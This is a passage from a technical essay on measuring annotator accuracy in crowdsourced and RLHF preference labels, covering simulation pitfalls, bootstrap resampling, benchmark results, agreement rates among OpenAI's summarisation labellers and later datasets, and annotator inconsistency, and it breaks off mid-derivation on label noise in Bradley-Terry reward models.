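A semi-synthetic experiment keeps some real data and simulates the rest. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), for example, randomises up to half of the annotators' labels in Dopanim, a real dataset. The experimenter knows how much noise this adds, but not how accurate the annotators were to begin with.

Kurve and colleagues instead used real items and made a crowd out of 100 classifiers. Each simulated worker is a collection of simple decision trees trained one after another, with later trees concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Workers with more trees are more skilled, and each tree learns from a different random part of the training data so that the workers differ. No formula determines which items they get wrong. Many of them may mistake an unclear recording of a vowel for the same other vowel.

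The study compares several methods, including two new ones, neither of which needs gold items. The first is an EM method that assumes a formula for the chance of a correct answer, based on the worker's skill and honesty and the item's difficulty. The second is a weighted vote that assumes no such formula. It gives more weight to workers who usually agree with the result and negative weight to those who usually disagree.

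EM made fewer mistakes than the weighted vote in all five settings when the votes were generated from EM's own formula. When the difficulty of the items varied least, EM got an average of 2.6 labels wrong, compared with 5.3 for the weighted vote. The weighted vote did better on real vowel recordings labelled by classifiers, getting 11 to 13 of 100 labels wrong while EM got 14 to 16 wrong. Each setting had only five trials, so a gap of three labels in one setting would mean little on its own, but the weighted vote was ahead in every setting.

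Kurve and colleagues then replaced 10% of the classifiers with adversaries, and EM performed best in four of the five settings. But the adversaries' answers were generated from the EM method's own formula, which may explain part of its advantage, so the result is weak evidence about real saboteurs.

### Workers who suit the estimator

An estimator has an unfair advantage if the simulated workers follow the model it is based on. Its assumptions about the form of their errors are then correct, and it only has to estimate the parameters. Real annotators may not follow any such model.

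In 2023, Fang, Shen and colleagues measured this advantage in *TDG4Crowd*, using LabelMe, a set of images in eight categories labelled by 59 people. They fitted several standard models of annotators, including Dawid-Skene and GLAD, to the real labels and used each model to generate new ones. When only 1,000 of the images kept their real labels, methods for combining labels were much more accurate on the generated data than on the real data, and they ranked differently.

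Fang and colleagues propose training a neural network on real labels to imitate both the annotators and the items. Its labels matched the real distribution more closely than the standard models' labels did. However, a generator can match the frequency of each label without reproducing which annotators make the same mistakes, and those shared mistakes matter most for estimating accuracy.

Another remedy is to deliberately violate the estimator's assumptions. Zhao and colleagues gave 8 good and 16 bad workers 500 easy items, which everyone got right, and 250 hard ones, on which the good workers were 95% accurate and the bad ones 54%. *AltRA-Test* (2026) creates shared errors by choosing one wrong label for each item and having several annotators give it.

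Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulate the effect of such errors. Two annotators and a classifier label items, some of which are hard for all three. The goal is to estimate how strongly the true label depends on another variable, and the correct value is 1. Methods that treated the classifier's labels, one annotator's labels or the annotators' majority label as correct gave estimates that were too low by 0.41 to 0.85. None of their 95% intervals contained the correct value in 1,000 runs of each scenario. The majority label failed because both annotators tended to err on the same hard items. Methods that used expert-checked labels for a random subset of the items had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the correct value in 94% to 96% of runs.

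The choice of measure also mattered. The same majority labels gave an estimated share of "yes" items that was off by less than one point on average, so an experimenter who looked only at the bias of that share would have missed the problem.

A small example shows how completely a ranking can change. Three annotators are each 80% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no items, but the pattern of their errors differs from crowd to crowd:

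- **Independent errors.** This is the crowd from the start of the section.
- **Shared hard items.** As in the earlier example, all three are always right on half of the items and 60% accurate on the other half.
- **Separate blind spots.** Each has misread a different rule in the instructions. Each rule covers a different fifth of the items, and the annotator who misread it gets all of those items wrong and everything else right.

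The table gives the average estimate of an annotator's accuracy, with the RMSE in percentage points in brackets. The last column shows the results of scoring each annotator on 100 random gold items instead.

| Crowd | Majority scoring | Agreement equations | 100 gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84% (4.2) | 80% (1.9) | 80% (4.0) |
| Shared hard items | 88% (8.1) | 86% (6.2) | 80% (4.0) |
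| Separate blind spots | 80% (1.3) | 72% (8.1) | 80% (4.0) |

Each estimator is the most accurate one in one crowd. With separate blind spots, no two annotators are wrong about the same item, so the majority is always right and scoring against it is as good as scoring against an answer key. The agreement equations assume that some errors coincide by chance. When none do, annotators who are 80% accurate agree less often than the equations predict, so the estimate is too low. More unlabelled items would reduce the scatter but not these biases.

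An experimenter who simulated only one of these crowds could recommend any of the three methods, depending on the crowd chosen. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated this danger with a prediction method they had invented for the purpose and did not expect to beat existing ones. In their preregistered simulations, it performed almost exactly like a standard method. They then made it look superior by changing the simulated data, dropping that standard method from the comparison and reporting only the favourable conditions.

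Pawel and colleagues recommend publishing the plan before running the simulations and reporting the random error in the results. They also want reviewers to ask for conditions in which a new method should do badly. Bonald and Combes report such a case, in which half the annotators guess and the other half have a skill of 0.3. Ten rounds of EM clearly beat their triangular estimation there, which they attribute to the small number of items. With 1,000 items, any two annotators both label only about 62, which is very few for measuring such a weak tendency to agree.

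## Testing estimators on real labels by hiding the answers and resampling

With real labels, the experimenter doesn't have to guess how annotators make mistakes. The experimenter takes a crowd dataset with known true labels, hides those labels, and runs each estimator on the annotators' votes alone. The experimenter then uses the true labels to measure how often each annotator was right. Joglekar and colleagues tested their intervals on random trios this way.

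Measured accuracy is a weaker standard than a synthetic worker's exact accuracy, especially for annotators with few labels. An estimator that recovered every true label would match an annotator's measured accuracy perfectly and still poorly predict their accuracy on the next 1,000 items. The answer key may also contain mistakes, which count against any estimator that gets those items right.

### The bootstrap, step by step

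One dataset gives only one error for each estimator, and a different set of items might have reversed their order. The bootstrap imitates collecting new datasets by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand. For a dataset of $N$ items:

1. Draw $N$ items at random with replacement, each with all its votes and its true label. Some items appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Run every estimator on the votes in this resample.
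3. Measure each annotator's accuracy from the true labels in the resample, and calculate each estimator's average error.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or so. The middle 95% of an estimator's errors gives a 95% interval.

Resampling has to draw whole items, with all their votes kept together. If two annotators tend to be wrong about the same items, drawing each vote separately would destroy that pattern.

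To compare two estimators, the experimenter subtracts one's error from the other's within each resample. Suppose their average errors are 5 and 4 points, each with a standard deviation of 1 point across resamples. If the errors were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a gap of 1 point would be weak evidence that one estimator is better. But a resample full of hard items usually raises both errors. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.45 points, and the gap is more than twice that.

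Resampling only the items treats the annotators as fixed, which is suitable when the goal is to score those particular annotators. But researchers usually use a benchmark to make the broader claim that one estimator will also do better with other annotators, so chance variation in who took part matters too. With 34 annotators, for example, a correlation of 0.90 between estimated and measured accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95.

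The experimenter should then resample annotators as well, but an annotator drawn twice agrees with their own copy on every item, so an estimator that assumes independent errors will rate both copies as excellent. It is safer to run the estimators on the original crowd and resample annotators only when averaging the estimators' errors, although this ignores how a different crowd would have changed the estimates.

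A parametric bootstrap generates new votes instead of reusing old ones. The experimenter fits a model to the real votes, simulates votes from the fitted model for the same annotators and items, and fits the model again to the simulated votes. Because the experimenter knows the accuracies used in the simulation, the second fit shows the estimator's bias as well as its spread, even if the real items have no true labels.

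This only works if the model is right. For the earlier trio of annotators with shared hard items, the agreement equations give an accuracy of 86% instead of the true 80%. A parametric bootstrap would simulate annotators who are 86% accurate and make independent errors. The second fit would then return 86% on average, so the estimator would appear unbiased.

Resampling the real items would not expose the error either, because every resample contains the same shared mistakes. More data would narrow the interval around the wrong value. A typical 95% interval would run from 83% to 89% with 1,000 items and from 85% to 87% with 10,000. Checking the estimates against an answer key would reveal the bias, unless whoever wrote the key made the same mistakes as the annotators.

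### Benchmarks that score only the final labels

In *SQUARE* (2013), Sheshadri and Lease compared majority voting with several models on ten public crowd datasets and found that every method beat every other under some condition. On the seven datasets with two possible labels, the Dawid-Skene method got an average of 82.2% of the final labels right and majority voting got 79.2%. GLAD, the model with item difficulty, got 78.7%, and a version of the one-coin model got 77.2%.

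Sheshadri and Lease then replaced the real votes with simulated ones but kept the record of who had labelled which item. They drew a new accuracy for each worker, with the same spread as in the real data, and made the errors random. With an average worker accuracy of 75%, majority voting scored 82.4%, close to its result on the real votes. Dawid-Skene scored 91.2%, increasing its lead from three points to about nine. They warn that such large differences may be an artefact of the simulation. A likely reason is that the simulated errors were independent, as Dawid-Skene assumes, and the real ones were not.

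*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on five datasets. In four of the datasets, workers chose among fixed labels. The table gives the share of final labels that were correct.

| Task | Votes per item | Majority | Dawid-Skene | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 64.6% |
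| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 45.3% |
| How adult is a website? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% | 35.3% |

No method was always the best, but the 1979 method came within half a point of the best one every time. In the fifth dataset, workers rated the emotion in a text on a scale from −100 to 100, and the plain average of their answers beat all three methods that weight workers by quality.

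On the website dataset, every method got only about 36% of the labels right, even though the average worker was 65% accurate. In a similar set of website ratings in Sheshadri and Lease's benchmark, the majority was right 88% of the time. Perhaps the few workers who gave most of the answers were much worse than average, or something is wrong with the answer key. In either case, we can't learn much from this dataset about which method is best.

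Zheng and colleagues also used resampling to study entrance tests. Only the tweet workers had taken a real test, so for the other datasets they drew 20 of each worker's answers with replacement and checked them against the true labels. They used these scores as starting points for the methods. The effect on the Dawid-Skene method ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.2. Even these gains may be overstated, because the simulated tests used true labels of the same items that the methods then had to label.

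Bonald and Combes tried their triangular estimation on six real datasets. They removed every worker with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise no method consistently matched majority voting. They scored only the final labels, although the true labels would also have let them measure each worker's accuracy. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels.

| Dataset | Majority | Belief propagation | EM, 10 rounds | Triangular |
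|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 24 | 28 | 28 | 18 |
| Dog | 18 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Duchenne | 28 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| RTE | 10 | 50 | 16 | 38 |
| Temp | 6 | 43 | 6 | 8 |
| Web | 14 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Belief propagation, which was close to the best possible result in all the simulations, did no better than a coin flip on RTE, where workers judge whether one statement follows from another. Triangular estimation also did badly there, probably because the workers shared so few items. RTE has 800 items with ten votes each from a pool of 164 workers, so two workers had fewer than three items in common on average. Two workers who share only one item must agree on either all or none of their shared items, which makes their votes look strongly related. Triangular estimation favours strongly related partners, so it will tend to choose pairs with very little shared data.

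### Benchmarks that also score the annotators

In 2018, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models and majority voting on four datasets in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. For each method, they estimated each annotator's accuracy as how often the annotator had given the final label the method inferred, then correlated these estimates with the annotators' measured accuracy.

The table shows results for RTE and Phrase Detectives. In Phrase Detectives, an online game, 294 players labelled how phrases are used in a text, such as whether a phrase introduces something new or refers to something already mentioned. MACE is a model in which an annotator either gives the true label or picks one without regard to the item.

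| Method | RTE: correct labels | RTE: annotator correlation | Game: correct labels | Game: annotator correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 90% | 0.78 | 88% | 0.77 |
| One confusion matrix for everyone | 89% | 0.84 | 87% | 0.75 |
| Dawid-Skene | 92% | 0.89 | 94% | 0.88 |
| Dawid-Skene with pooling prior | 93% | 0.90 | 89% | 0.76 |
| MACE | 93% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.86 |

Majority voting and the model with one shared matrix produced about equally good labels on RTE, but the shared-matrix model was better at distinguishing between annotators. In the game, the pooling prior gave better labels than majority voting but no better scores for the players. Paun and colleagues attribute the pooling prior's weak result to the mix of players, because a few very good players made most of the annotations and many much weaker ones made the rest.

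The game also came with a list of seven players who had admitted to spamming and 19 who were known to be good. Majority scoring's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the spammers' measured accuracies but only 0.65 with the good players', while Dawid-Skene's correlated at 1.00 and 0.99. The spammers almost always gave the most common label, which is easy to check against any reasonable consensus. The good players also used the rarer labels, which the majority often got wrong.

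Like rank correlations, these figures can't show whether a method rates everyone too highly.

On RTE, Paun and colleagues' version of the Dawid-Skene method got 8% of the labels wrong, while Bonald and Combes's ten rounds of EM got 16% wrong. Both used the same 8,000 votes, because every RTE worker had at least 20 labels and so the filter removed nobody. The difference must come from the starting points, the priors or other implementation details, so a benchmark result for one program may not hold for another with the same name.

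*CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022), a method developed at the company Cleanlab, takes a weighted average of an image classifier's predictions and the annotators' votes. An annotator's weight depends on how often they agree with others, and the classifier's weight depends on how often it matches the majority. The method then scores annotators partly on how often they match the resulting consensus and partly on the probability that the weighted average gives their labels. Disagreeing with an uncertain consensus therefore lowers an annotator's score less than disagreeing with a firm one.

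CROWDLAB was tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with about 50 human labels each. The main test started with the 25 least accurate annotators and added others from worst to best until every image had at least one label, which took 511 annotators. CROWDLAB ranked the annotators better overall than rival methods, including Dawid-Skene and GLAD, and usually produced the best final labels.

Much of the advantage probably came from the classifier. With the stronger of two classifiers, the 100 majority labels that CROWDLAB rated least reliable contained 21 times as many mistakes as 100 random ones. The figure was 15 times for Dawid-Skene and 22 times for the classifier alone. The main test also suits a classifier, because there is no agreement to measure when an image has a single vote. However, Goh and colleagues report that CROWDLAB also did well on the full dataset, where every image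 has dozens of votes.

### Testing the models' assumptions

A method can score best on a benchmark even if its assumptions are false, so *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) tests the assumptions directly. It uses seven public binary-label datasets, including RTE and Temp, which also appear in three of the benchmarks above.

Under the one-coin model, a worker is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items. To test this, Burrell and Schoenebeck calculated the difference between each worker's two accuracies and took the median over all workers. They then shuffled the true labels among the items 999 times, without changing which answers counted as correct, and recalculated the median each time. If the true label made no difference to accuracy, the real median would look like the shuffled ones. The real median was larger than all 999 shuffled medians in five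 datasets, and larger than at least 98% of them in the other two.

The median difference ranged from 6.5 points for judging the sentiment of film reviews to 41 points for recognising birds. Zheng and colleagues give a plausible reason for such a gap in their product data. A worker needs to spot only one difference to know that two products differ, but has to check every feature to be sure they are the same.

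For RTE, the median difference was 13.8 points, with a bootstrap interval of 13.1 to 20.0. The interval is lopsided because random noise makes absolute differences larger, and resampling adds more noise. Shuffling the data typically gave a median of 8.8 points by chance, so the real difference is probably smaller than 13.8 points and may lie below the whole interval. The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, because the real and shuffled medians contain similar amounts of noise.

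Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested whether items with the same true label are equally hard. The Dawid-Skene model, which assumes that they are, fitted best in three datasets. In the other four, a model with a separate difficulty for each item fitted better, although in one of these Dawid-Skene did better on one of the two criteria. More complicated models of difficulty did not improve the fit further.

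Some workers had perfect scores, but a check much like a parametric bootstrap suggests that they were mostly lucky. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the other workers' accuracies on a logarithmic scale, drew a new accuracy for every worker from it, and simulated how many items each would get right. The simulated crowds often had more workers with extreme scores than the real crowds.

### Replacing an annotator with a language model

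*AltRA-Test* is a bootstrap test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator when there are no true labels. It needs at least three human labels and one model label per item. It doesn't use the annotators' identities, so different people can label different items.

1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels. This is the human panel.
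3. Replace one of the three at random with the model's label. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance like kappa, for the human panels ($R_h$) and for the mixed ones ($R_m$).
5. Calculate $R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$. The last term is the loss of agreement that the test tolerates.
6. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the result is positive in at least about 95% of the resamples.

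If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, the tolerated loss is 0.04, so the mixed panels' alpha has to be convincingly above 0.56.

The researchers chose the factor of 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the true labels. Each item had six labels from simulated humans and one from a simulated model, all chosen from four possible labels. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the humans passed, as did fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models passed. Two earlier tests, which require the same annotators to label every item, passed fewer of the more accurate models when they passed the same share of the less accurate ones.

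Because of the tolerated loss, some models that are less accurate than the humans can pass if there are enough items. Suppose the four labels are equally common and the humans are 70% accurate, with independent errors. Their alpha is 0.36, so the tolerated loss is 0.064. A model that is 62.5% accurate lowers alpha by only 0.04. It will often fail with 200 items, because the estimates are noisy, but it is almost certain to pass with many thousands. A project that can't accept a drop of several percentage points in accuracy needs a smaller factor.

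The researchers then tested 18 language models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. With a standard prompt that asks the model to reason first, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, they passed in 95. Some of that increase may be luck, since each model had more chances to pass. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the humans' alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panels reached only 0.61.

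CIFAR-10H has true labels, so the researchers could check the test's verdicts there. The average human was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on an easy task with clear answers.

On harder tasks, the test, like other agreement measures, can't detect errors that the model shares with the humans. A model can also pass against the whole pool of annotators while disagreeing with part of it. In a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed overall with their best prompts, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

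Low human agreement makes a pass less meaningful, because the tolerated loss grows as agreement falls. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha dropped below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2, but it was lower in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs: 0.12 for generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for speech.

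## How accurate were OpenAI's summarisation labellers?

Few AI developers publish enough about their preference labels for anyone to estimate how accurate those labels are. An early exception is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which used the standard form of RLHF to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. Each preference label was a choice between two summaries of the same post.

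In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, labellers preferred summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the team put much more work into quality control. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers, and wrote detailed instructions. They then recruited labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. During paid training, the new labellers sometimes saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

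Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Most comparisons went to only one labeller, but 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers occasionally labelled comparisons too. They also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the lowest performers.

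The table shows the resulting agreement rates, with standard errors where the paper gives them.

| Comparisons | Who | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two labellers | 72% |
| Training data | A labeller and a researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Training data with several labels per comparison | One labeller and a researcher | 72% |
| Training data with several labels per comparison | Majority of three labellers and a researcher | 77% |
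| Two summaries from the same small model | A labeller and a researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| Two summaries from the same small model | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |

In the last two rows, labellers seem to agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. Labellers' agreement with researchers also varied with the comparison, from about 65% when the least proficient labellers judged very similar summaries to about 85% in the best case.

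### From agreement to accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues measure labeller accuracy by agreement with a researcher. But a researcher is a poor answer key. Two researchers disagree about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect labeller would often disagree with a researcher.

The agreement equation for pairs of annotators can correct for this, although Stiennon and colleagues did not make this calculation. If two equally skilled labellers agree 72% of the time, the square of their skill is 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, so each has a skill of 0.66 and an accuracy of about 83%. For researchers, the same calculation gives a skill of 0.68 and an accuracy of 84%.

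The result for three labellers provides a rough check. If each is 83% accurate, their majority vote is right 92% of the time, which is a skill of 0.85, so it should agree with a researcher on (1 + 0.85 × 0.68)/2 = 79% of comparisons. The observed agreement was 77%.

This is a fairly good match, but the estimate of 83% rests on several assumptions:

- **One summary in each pair is truly better.** Otherwise there is nothing to be accurate about.
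- **Errors are independent.** The labellers had learned from the same researchers, kept their jobs partly by agreeing with them, and discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room. Any mistakes they shared would make 83% an overestimate.
- **All comparisons are equally hard.** Suppose instead that labellers and researchers flip a coin on 19% of comparisons and are 87% accurate on the rest. This reproduces both the 72% and the 77%, but average accuracy is then 80%.
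- **The researchers are equally accurate everywhere.** Their 73% comes from a different set of comparisons than the labellers' 72%.

The agreement rates also exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. Agreement would probably have been lower if the team had forced a choice on those too.

### Why dropping the worst labellers didn't help

Stiennon and colleagues report, without figures, that leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. They also found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but that including them still improved the reward model.

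The most likely reason is that a mediocre labeller's choices still contain information. By the same equation, someone who agrees with researchers 65% of the time is 72% accurate. Because most comparisons had a single label, dropping this person's labels would also remove nearly all the comparisons they judged from the training data.

There may also have been few bad labellers left to drop, because the team had screened people during training and dismissed the worst. Agreement rates are a noisy way to find any who remained. With 100 shared comparisons, a labeller's agreement rate has a standard error of 4.5 points, or about seven points when converted to accuracy. A good labeller who was given many hard comparisons could easily look like a poor one.

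Another possibility is that the test could not detect the benefit. The team chose between reward models by how well they predicted the choices labellers were confident about. If the labellers with poor agreement had different tastes, removing their labels from training would make the model worse at predicting their choices in the test data.

### Agreement in newer datasets

More recent projects report similar agreement, although they ask people to judge very different things. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts compared finished work from their own occupations and took over an hour per comparison. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had six software engineers and researchers compare transcripts of customer-service agents. *TaP* (2025) checked human agreement on 300 samples from a method for generating preference data automatically. *LegalRewardBench* (2026)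 had people compare answers to legal questions using a scoring guide.

The last column converts each agreement rate to an accuracy in the same way as for the summaries, so it depends on the same assumptions.

| Source | Agreement between people | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 83% |
| *TaP* | almost 80% | about 89% |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 82% |
| Chang and colleagues | 68% | 80% |
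| *LegalRewardBench* | about 80% | about 89% |

Experts who spent an hour on the work agreed with each other no more often than people judging Reddit summaries did, though the professional work was presumably harder to judge. The legal figure comes from a check of 5% of 1,331 pairs, so its standard error is about five points. Chang and colleagues' figure is an average across pairs of annotators, whose agreement ranged from 56% to 81%. When both annotators said they were certain, they agreed 78% of the time.

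Some datasets report much higher agreement because their developers removed annotations that disagreed. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024), up to five people rated each answer and the developers kept the three ratings most in agreement. After this and other quality checks, a weighted version of kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Keeping the closest three ratings can produce agreement even when people answer at random. If five people answer a two-way question by flipping coins, at least three always give the same answer, so the remaining labels agree perfectly.

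The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has a weighted kappa of 0.890 across 40,476 comparisons. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so it barely falls when two people slightly prefer opposite answers. It is therefore not comparable with the raw agreement rates in the table.

### Mistakes, tastes and missing opinions

People can disagree about two AI outputs for different reasons. One annotator may make a mistake, such as overlooking an invented fact in a summary. Two careful annotators may differ in taste, such as how much detail they want. An annotator with no opinion may also pick an answer because the form requires one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which a project team should try to fix, from disagreement caused by personal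 beliefs, which the team should record.

Agreement rates can't separate these causes. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but in every pair of summaries 83% of people prefer one and 17% prefer the other. Two random people would still agree 72% of the time, and majorities would behave exactly as in the calculation above. The 83% would then measure how popular the favourite summary is rather than labellers' accuracy.

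"Accuracy" has a meaning if a project decides whose judgement counts. Stiennon and colleagues chose their own, defining the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". A labeller who prefers a different style is then inaccurate in the sense that they are not measuring what the researchers asked for. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights that a colleague could point out, though some researchers may just have given way.

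Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. After they set aside cases where everyone was indifferent or had only slight preferences, annotators favoured different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's. They then read samples of these pairs and listed possible causes of the disagreement, often several for one pair.

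| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

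This is good evidence that many disagreements could be matters of taste, but it doesn't show that they were. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. Their list of causes includes errors in the AI's answers but not inattentive annotators. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless choice can look like a preference for the shorter one.

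Asking the same person twice is more informative, because someone with stable tastes should make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

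People agreed with themselves about as often as OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other. The tasks are different and the standard error is about five points, but the result makes it hard to attribute most disagreement to stable differences in taste. If each person has a fixed preference and independently misreports it at the same rate each time, 68% self-agreement means they report it correctly only 80% of the time. Answering "about the same" the second time would also count as a change, so some of the inconsistency may be mild.

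*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people what a household robot should do, has every annotator answer the same 20 scenarios twice. It gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent, but this doesn't measure their accuracy.

### Do annotators have preferences at all?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels in RLHF don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on opinion-survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer that reflects no actual opinion a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, so a small change in wording can change the answer.

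Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

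These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also relied on subject matter to classify the cases. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every inconsistent score for one as a non-attitude, although carelessness could produce the same scores.

In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators from *PluriHarms* flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the dataset to study disagreement, and had a hundred people each rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

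Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across random sets of prompts, and classed anyone whose ratio was above the median as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict.

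The details in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. Removing the inconsistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and removing the consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure probably adds the two together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

Some of these flips would happen whichever annotators one removed. If 55 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, removing a random half of them leaves a majority for "not harmful" about 12% of the time. PluriHarms has many such prompts because Li and colleagues chose borderline ones, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Far fewer verdicts would flip in a dataset of mostly clear cases.

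But chance isn't the whole explanation, because the consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues use this systematic difference to answer the objection that inconsistency is noise that averages out over many annotators. If inconsistent people are also more lenient, averaging over more of them doesn't remove the difference.

The bigger problem is that annotators can look inconsistent on this measure because they distinguish mild prompts from severe ones. If an annotator gives mild prompts a 20 and severe ones an 80 in every theme, their ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so they look inconsistent. An annotator who ignores severity and gives every prompt about child safety an 80 and every prompt about privacy a 20 would look perfectly consistent, because their ratings don't vary within a theme. Removing "inconsistent" annotators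 could therefore remove the people who read the prompts most carefully.

Reworded prompts give better evidence of unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The test used only three pairs, though, and people may have seen a real difference between some of the wordings.

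Critics could also reply that inattention explains these results and that projects already know how to screen for it. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the prompt's wording and subject. This makes pure carelessness a less likely explanation, but a person can pass an attention check and still read the next prompt too quickly.

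Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. OpenAI gained nothing by dropping labellers with poor agreement, which is a reason to doubt that it would, although a labeller can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that projects repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats, like 20 gold items, are too few to justify dismissing an annotator, but 20 repeats from each of 50 annotators would be enough to measure the group's average consistency to within a percentage point or two.

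## What random labelling errors do to a reward model

If OpenAI's summarisation labellers were 83% accurate, about one in six of their preference labels was wrong. The harm this does depends partly on which labels are wrong. The simplest case is random flips, where every label has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the two answers contain.

### Flipped labels in the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward $r$, and an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

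$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_1-r_2))}$$

This gives the 73% and 88% in the first section, for gaps of 1 and 2 points. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons show only differences in reward, so adding 10 points to every answer's reward leaves these percentages the same.

Now suppose that a share $e$ of the labels flips at random. A label favours answer 1 if the annotator preferred answer 1 and the label didn't flip, or if the annotator preferred answer 2 and it did:

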